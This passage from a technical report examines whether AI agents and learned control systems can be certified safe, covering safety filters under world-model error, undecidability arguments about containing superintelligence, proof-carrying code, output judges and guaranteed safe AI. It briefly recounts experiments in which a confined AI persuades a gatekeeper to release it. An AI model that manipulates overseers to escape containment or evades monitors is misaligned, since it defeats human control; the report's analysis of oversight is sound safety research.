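The set B ≤ 0 is therefore invariant for the real system if the model satisfies the stricter condition that B(g(x)) ≤ −Lε whenever B(x) ≤ 0. The required margin, Lε, doesn't grow with the number of steps, because the condition applies at each step to the system's true state.

The certificate for the rotating point has no such margin, because rotation doesn't change its distance from the origin. If the real point also drifts outwards by 0.01 at each step, it can start in a corner of the square and reach the unsafe set at step 159.

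Now suppose the model also moves the point 10 per cent closer to the origin at each step. A point at distance R moves to 0.9R in the model and to at most 0.9R + ε in the real system. The disc of radius R is invariant for the real system if 0.9R + ε ≤ R, or ε ≤ 0.1R. With R just below 3, the certificate holds for errors of almost 0.3 per step.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for the case where −B shrinks by at most a fraction α per step in the model. The real system may leave the set B ≤ 0, but it stays in the larger set B ≤ Lε/α, which must therefore also avoid the unsafe set. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the extra margin is 0.1.

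The same idea works when a controller chooses the inputs. Increasing the margin in the algorithm from *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* lets it account for bounded noise, but the certified set becomes smaller and may be empty.

### Why the error bound is hard to obtain

The bound ε must hold for every state in the certified set, including states that never appear in the data. Measurements alone cannot establish this, because the true dynamics could do anything between measured states. An engineer must also assume a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to another. Even with such a limit, the number of measurements needed to cover the set with a grid grows exponentially with the dimension of the state (the curse of dimensionality).

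Prior knowledge can replace much of this data. Wooding and colleagues recovered the dynamics of their two-variable system from a single short trajectory. This worked because the data had no noise and their list of six functions included every term in the true equations. An engineer may have such a list for a pendulum, but nobody has one for a busy street.

In an open environment, the dynamics can also change after the measurements end. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One existing safety filter estimated the model's uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks. In the slippery area, the predictions still agreed but were all wrong, and the car hit an obstacle.

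Cao and Bansal's filter measures the error directly by comparing each prediction with the next observation. When the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible next states and acts on the most dangerous one. In the slippery area, it steered the car away in time. They also tested it on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter.

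The method cannot react to an error before observing it, and Cao and Bansal state that it gives no formal safety guarantee. Their statistical bound on the prediction error assumes that the robot's trajectories resemble those used for calibration. The filter's interventions can violate this assumption by leading the robot into situations that the calibration data do not contain.

For models that use a latent, even zero prediction error is not enough to certify the real system. Suppose a system has two variables, one that halves at each step and one that doubles, and the latent contains only the first. A model that halves the latent predicts it perfectly, while the second variable grows without limit. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system with this kind of failure and prove that no monitor that sees only the latent can detect it. A certificate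 can still hold for the real system if the discarded variables contract, but it needs two margins, one for the model's error and one for how much safety can differ between states with the same latent.

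## Do these results show that advanced AI agents cannot be certified safe?

No. The results rule out a procedure that gives the right answer for every agent in a broad class, but certifying one agent does not require such a procedure. They do imply that some safe systems have no safety proof, and that no agent can run exactly the harmless programs and refuse the rest. Several papers draw the stronger conclusion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

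1. An advanced AI agent has rich learned dynamics, so it belongs to a class of systems for which reachability is undecidable, or intractable if the number of steps is limited.
2. To certify the agent is to decide whether it can reach an unsafe state.
3. No algorithm, or no fast one, decides this for every system in the class.
4. Therefore nobody can certify the agent.

### Harm that depends on the halting problem

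The best-known version comes from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. The paper defines an AI as containable if some control strategy stops the AI from acting when it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise.

The proof takes any program T and builds a new one that runs T and then does something harmful. Running T by itself harms nobody, so the new program is harmful if and only if T halts. An algorithm that correctly decided whether any given program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem.

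This proves that no algorithm can recognise harm in all programs. To extend this result to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program. Their conclusion depends on this assumption. But an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and engineers can still prove properties of the software on it.

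A monitor could also contain the new program without predicting whether T stops, by letting it run and blocking the harmful operation when it comes. That works here because the harm is a single recognisable operation. In other cases, such as the car one metre from the wall, the monitor has to act earlier, so it needs a safe set as well as the unsafe one.

### Rice's theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

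The proof generalises the construction with T. Suppose that a program which never gives any output lacks the property, and let Q be a program that has it. For any program M, build one that first runs M and then behaves like Q. If M stops, the new program gives the same outputs as Q and has the property. If M runs forever, the new program gives no output and lacks the property. An algorithm for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. (If programs without outputs have the property, the same proof works with a Q that lacks it.)

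Rice's theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written or runs, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses this limit to challenge the claim about containment. Two programs can give the same outputs even if one briefly writes a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it. Because keeping a secret depends on more than a program's outputs, Rice's theorem does not settle whether an algorithm can decide if a program keeps its secrets.

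Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, and a direct reduction supports this for at least one natural definition. Suppose "contained" means never writing a certain secret into memory or output. A program can run T in an encoding that avoids the secret, then write the secret only if T stops, so deciding whether the program is contained would also decide whether T stops. The objection therefore corrects the use of Rice's theorem but does not make containment easier to decide.

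More importantly for certification, Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but designers choose which program to build. They can choose one whose safety they know how to prove.

### Safety that is too expensive to check

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) relies mainly on intractability rather than undecidability. It borrows a rule from risk analysis that an accident must be rarer the more deaths it could cause. In the simplest version, an accident that kills 1,000 people must be 1,000 times less likely than one that kills a single person. As AI systems become able to do more damage, the acceptable error rate therefore falls towards zero. Checking whether a system meets that rate is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error.

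This conclusion assumes that the AI's architecture can represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and that a verifier must guarantee safety for every possible input. These assumptions make verification hard for the worst functions the architecture can represent, but they do not imply that training produces such functions or that designers must accept them.

Yao also argues that safe policies have measure zero among all possible policies, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. The argument holds only if the safety rule depends on facts missing from the training data. Even then, measure zero means only that a policy chosen at random would almost surely be unsafe. It does not rule out choosing a safe one deliberately, just as a person can pick a point on the diagonal of a square even though a random point would almost surely miss it.

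The paper's broadest claim is that no system can be both AI and safety-critical in the engineering sense. Yao reasons that engineers would have to list every way such a system could fail, but people use machine learning precisely where they cannot write such lists. However, a safety requirement can be far simpler than the task. Nobody can list what a collision-avoidance network should do in every situation, yet verifiers have settled all the questions about such networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark. Yao ends with three options: limit capability, accept some unverifiable risk, or invent safety methods that do not rely on traditional verification. Yao does not include choosing designs that are easy to verify, unless that counts as limiting capability.

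### Agents that rewrite themselves

The most ambitious version concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like general intellectual abilities. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) combines Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita interprets these structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no verifier for all AGIs can be sound, complete and fast.

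The paper acknowledges that an algorithm can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, although this may take too long. It also describes whether a particular system ever goes wrong as an empirical question. The impossibility comes from requiring a verifier to work for all systems and configurations.

A separate part of the paper deals with AGIs that modify their own code. For certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita draws two further conclusions:

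- Even if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be.
- Only a system whose behaviour stops changing can have its safety certified permanently.

Neither claim follows from the theorem. The difficulty in its proof comes from not knowing whether the current program is safe. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input. Every successor answers no input except possibly 0, so the successor of a safe program is always unsafe, and an algorithm that outputs "unsafe" for every safe program is right.

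The conclusion about successors does hold for some rules of self-modification. Suppose the current program only prints the text of a machine M, and its successor runs M and does harm if M stops. The current program is safe whatever M is, but no algorithm can decide for every M whether the successor is safe. A designer who can choose the rule would avoid this one.

The claim about permanent certification has a counterexample under the same definition of safety. In it, each successor takes the current program's answer to the input 0, adds one, and gives the result for every input. If the current program answers 0 to that input, or doesn't answer, the successor never answers anything. This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it turns the safe program that always answers 0 into an unsafe one. But if the first version always answers 1, the next always answers 2, the one after that 3, and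 so on. The system's behaviour never stops changing, yet every version can be proved safe by induction.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers supervising one AGI with another, and argues that any supervisor able to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on forever. But a program that checks proofs can be much simpler than one that finds them. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a proof checker of about 300 lines that can check proofs in standard set theory. A supervisor can be that simple if the AGI it audits has to supply the proof.

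### From the class to the individual system

Premise 3 of the argument is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The same reasoning would show that nobody can certify the six-line counter program from the start of the report, yet that program has a short safety proof. Every system belongs to some undecidable class, so we cannot infer from membership alone whether a system has a safety proof.

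People can sometimes prove how individual machines behave even when no algorithm can do so for every machine. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of prediction with busy beavers, which are Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No algorithm can identify them in general. In 2016, researchers had still not settled about 40 machines with five states, although they believed that none of them ever stopped. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state machine, including these, with a computer-checked proof.

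Premise 2 is wrong to equate certifying with deciding, because a certifier is allowed to answer "unknown". A regulator could require developers to supply a safety proof and refuse every system that lacks one. This would reject some safe systems but never approve an unsafe one, provided the proofs rest on correct assumptions. An engineer who can prove only one of ten candidate designs safe can still use that one.

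Premise 1 is also weaker than it looks, because the undecidability proofs for networks require exact arithmetic or unlimited memory, which real agents lack. Finite systems still have exponential worst cases, so the argument could be restated with "intractable" in place of "undecidable", but it would still wrongly apply a result about a class of systems to each system in that class.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the hardness results more carefully. (Alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values.) The paper proves no new theorem. It notes that verification is NP-complete even for simple properties of ReLU networks and EXPSPACE-complete for one simplified type of transformer, which means it can require exponential memory. It says these results limit the prospect of a general procedure that works in open-ended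 use, but do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

This is a correct reading of the theorems, although "not solvable" in the title is a stronger claim. The paper's conclusion depends on the demand for guarantees across all the conditions in which people might use an AI system. Großmann defends this demand by pointing out that rare failures add up. If people used an agent a billion times a day and it failed once in a million uses, it would fail 1,000 times a day.

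### Agents that run any program

Defenders of the argument can reply that a single system may be able to simulate every system in the class. As an earlier section showed, one fixed network can simulate every machine, and the undecidable problem is then to determine what the network does from a given starting state. An AI agent that writes and runs code, or that receives arbitrary inputs, may be similar. Careful design does not remove this difficulty, because the designer does not choose the inputs.

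The reply is right about predicting what the agent will do with each input. But certification usually asks whether the agent is safe for all inputs together, which is a single question and may be easy to answer. An agent that runs every program it receives without restriction is unsafe, and one harmful program proves it. If a barrier limits what the programs can do, proving that the barrier works may be enough.

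Operating systems already rely on such barriers. Tegmark and Omohundro mention seL4, an operating system kernel with formally proven properties. It can run programs that nobody has verified, because the proofs cover what the kernel allows, whatever a program tries to do.

This also answers an argument in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), which uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to show that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably. Unpredictable behaviour can still be safe. Even if nobody can predict a strong chess program's next move, a few lines of code can guarantee that the move is legal.

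A barrier also makes an agent less useful, however. If programs can do harm by ordinary means, no agent can run every harmless program and refuse every harmful one, because that would require solving the halting problem. A safe agent must therefore refuse some harmless programs or restrict what all programs can do. This limit is permanent for an agent whose job is to run other people's code, and better engineering can only reduce how much usefulness is lost.

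### Safe systems that have no proof

Whichever reasonable set of axioms one uses, some safe systems have no safety proof. This holds for any class of systems where reachability is semi-decidable but undecidable, including the counter machines at the start of the report. If every safe system in such a class had a proof, an algorithm could decide reachability by searching for unsafe trajectories and safety proofs in parallel.

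There must be infinitely many safe systems that cannot be proved safe. If there were only finitely many, the algorithm could include a list of them and would then decide reachability, which is undecidable. Adding axioms can make some of these systems provably safe, but the same argument applies to the stronger axioms.

Such systems can be small. The machine mentioned at the start of the report, which searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms, is one example. Stefan O'Rear's version for the standard axioms of set theory has only 748 states. But O'Rear built it to be unprovable. The theorem does not show that any controller an engineer would want to use is unprovable, or how common unprovable systems are.

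An engineer usually has a reason to believe a design is safe, and that reason is often the outline of a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly observe that good programmers divide a large program into parts and have an argument for why each is correct. Systems whose safety cannot be proved matter more when nobody designed the mechanism, as with a trained network. If a long search for a proof fails, the engineer cannot tell whether the network is unsafe, safe but unprovable, or safe with a proof not yet found.

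Tegmark and Omohundro seem to deny that safe but unprovable systems exist in practice. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for every statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms. They argue that, because computers have finitely many states, someone can violate any safety property that has no proof.

If a fully specified finite system is safe, a list of all the states it can reach proves it. But the list may be far too long to write down, and unless NP equals PSPACE, some safe systems of n on-off switches have no proof whose length is polynomial in n. For systems with unlimited memory, the completeness theorem does not guarantee a proof, because it covers only statements that are true in every model of the axioms. A real machine may never stop, yet stop after an infinite number of steps in an unintended model that contains infinitely large "numbers".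 An adversary may still find a flaw in a system nobody has proved safe, but the lack of a short proof does not establish that there is a flaw.

### Choosing agents that have proofs

Several researchers accept the undecidability results and conclude that safety has to be part of the design from the start. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful AI systems run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. AI would find the program and the proof, and people would need to trust only the specification and the small proof checker. Even an untrustworthy AI could supply the proof, because checking a proof does not depend on where it came from.

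They do not expect the final programs to be neural networks. They think networks are valuable for their ability to learn, and that once a network has learned a method, researchers or other AI systems can extract it and write it as ordinary code. AI systems have since become much better at writing computer-checked proofs, as the paper predicted. Extracting what a large network has learned is a separate problem, and the paper gives no evidence for its hope that the resulting code would be short enough to verify.

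Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in response to the impossibility results in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide alignment for arbitrary AI systems. But they argue that every system built from a finite set of parts proven to have the required property, combined only in ways that preserve it, will also have that property, and that there are infinitely many such systems.

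One of their constructions puts a judge after the AI model. The judge is a program that approves or rejects each output, and a rejected output is replaced by a fixed one that the judge always approves. No one needs to understand the model for this to work. For example, a function that limits every number to the range from 0 to 1 guarantees an output in that range, whatever network produced the number.

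This is a counterexample to the view in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. But to keep an agent safe, a judge must keep the system inside a controlled invariant set, as the safety filters in the previous section must. Rejecting only the outputs that cause immediate harm is not enough.

The model must also stop, or the judge never gets an output to check. Melo and colleagues point out that even if a language model always stops after a fixed number of steps, an agent that calls it in a loop may never stop. They recommend limiting the agent's total number of steps or designing the agent so that it always reaches a final state.

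They also claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but this requires a further condition. For example, a program could take a number t, run a machine M for t steps, and give a bad output if M has stopped by then. The program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever gives a bad output would solve the halting problem. A fixed limit on the number of steps avoids this problem, because the program can then read only a limited amount of input.

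Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting systems to finite ones only moves the difficulty. Verifying one finite system is decidable but possibly intractable, and certifying all finite configurations is undecidable again. This is a fair objection to hopes for a universal verifier, but Melo and colleagues instead propose building systems from a provable class. They also acknowledge that decidability does not guarantee tractability or alignment.

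A broader programme, which includes proof-carrying code, appears in Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A guaranteed safe system in their sense needs three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model

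"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Only the top three levels count as strong guarantees. Level 8 bounds how much of the state space the tests have not yet covered, and level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. Testing by people who try to provoke bad behaviour ranks near the bottom.

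Dalrymple and colleagues avoid the undecidable cases partly by limiting how long an agent may run. After a fixed period, the agent could be required to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. They also suggest dividing a proof into smaller ones about individual components, and monitoring the world model during use, with a verified backup system ready to take over.

### Defining harm and modelling the world

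Many critics think the main obstacle is specifying the safety problem, which has little to do with computational hardness. Even if a machine could answer every reachability question instantly and correctly, an engineer would have to tell it which states are unsafe and how the world responds to the agent's actions. This takes two lines for a cart in front of a wall, but nobody knows how to do it for an agent that does business, gives medical advice or designs proteins.

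One example in Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that screens requests for synthetic DNA and rejects sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins. Its world model would have to capture how molecular structure leads to disease. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the necessary biology as a thousand years of progress away. Nobody yet knows what a great deal of human RNA does.

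The world model can also become wrong after certification. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a company optimise a protein interaction for a medicine. If a new pathogen later turns out to use a similar interaction, the same help becomes dangerous. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

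Harm through conversation is especially difficult to define. Fox recalls five experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and used only text chat to try to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. He succeeded three times. A judge that approves outputs one by one would need a definition of a manipulative message, but every sentence in such a conversation may look harmless.

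Proofs about single agents may not carry over to groups either. Großmann argues that aligned agents can produce harmful results together. A safety proof for one agent may rest on assumptions that other agents violate. For example, two cars can each have a proof that they stop in front of any stationary obstacle and still collide head-on, because the obstacle each one meets is moving.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism and offer several replies:

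- Most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal description of what the AI should do, so the difficulty is not specific to theirs.
- A specification can be stricter than necessary. It only has to guarantee safety, not describe it exactly.
- Safety of a whole system can be easier to define than correct behaviour of its parts. "The car does not hit anything" is simpler than a definition of correct object recognition.
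- AI systems can suggest specifications, criticise them, and find cases in which two of them disagree.

The point about other approaches is true, but it does not make the problem smaller, and people may trust a proof based on a wrong specification more than they should. Stricter specifications are more promising, and engineers already use them when they over-approximate reachable states. In an open environment, however, a specification that excludes everything possibly harmful may also exclude nearly everything useful. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a specification that only roughly matches what people mean by harm can fail when a capable AI optimises against it.

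Tegmark and Omohundro reply that much valuable work does not require a definition of harm. It is easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, and proving that a system meets this specification would make powerful AI systems harder to steal or misuse. Critics largely accept this. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it cannot replace work on the safety of general AI systems.

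In late 2026 Großmann described guaranteed safe AI as a different route to safety whose guarantees depend on the specification and the world model. Its proponents included this condition in their original definition. They disagree about how often engineers will be able to meet it, and no theorem about reachability can settle that disagreement.

The first obstacle to certification depends on the system. For the docking spacecraft in the 2026 competition, engineers have the equations of motion and a precise safety condition, so the first obstacle is computation. For a general-purpose agent, it is the lack of a specification and a world model. Even with both, computation would still be an obstacle, because a model detailed enough to represent people, markets and cells would have far more variables than verifiers can handle today.
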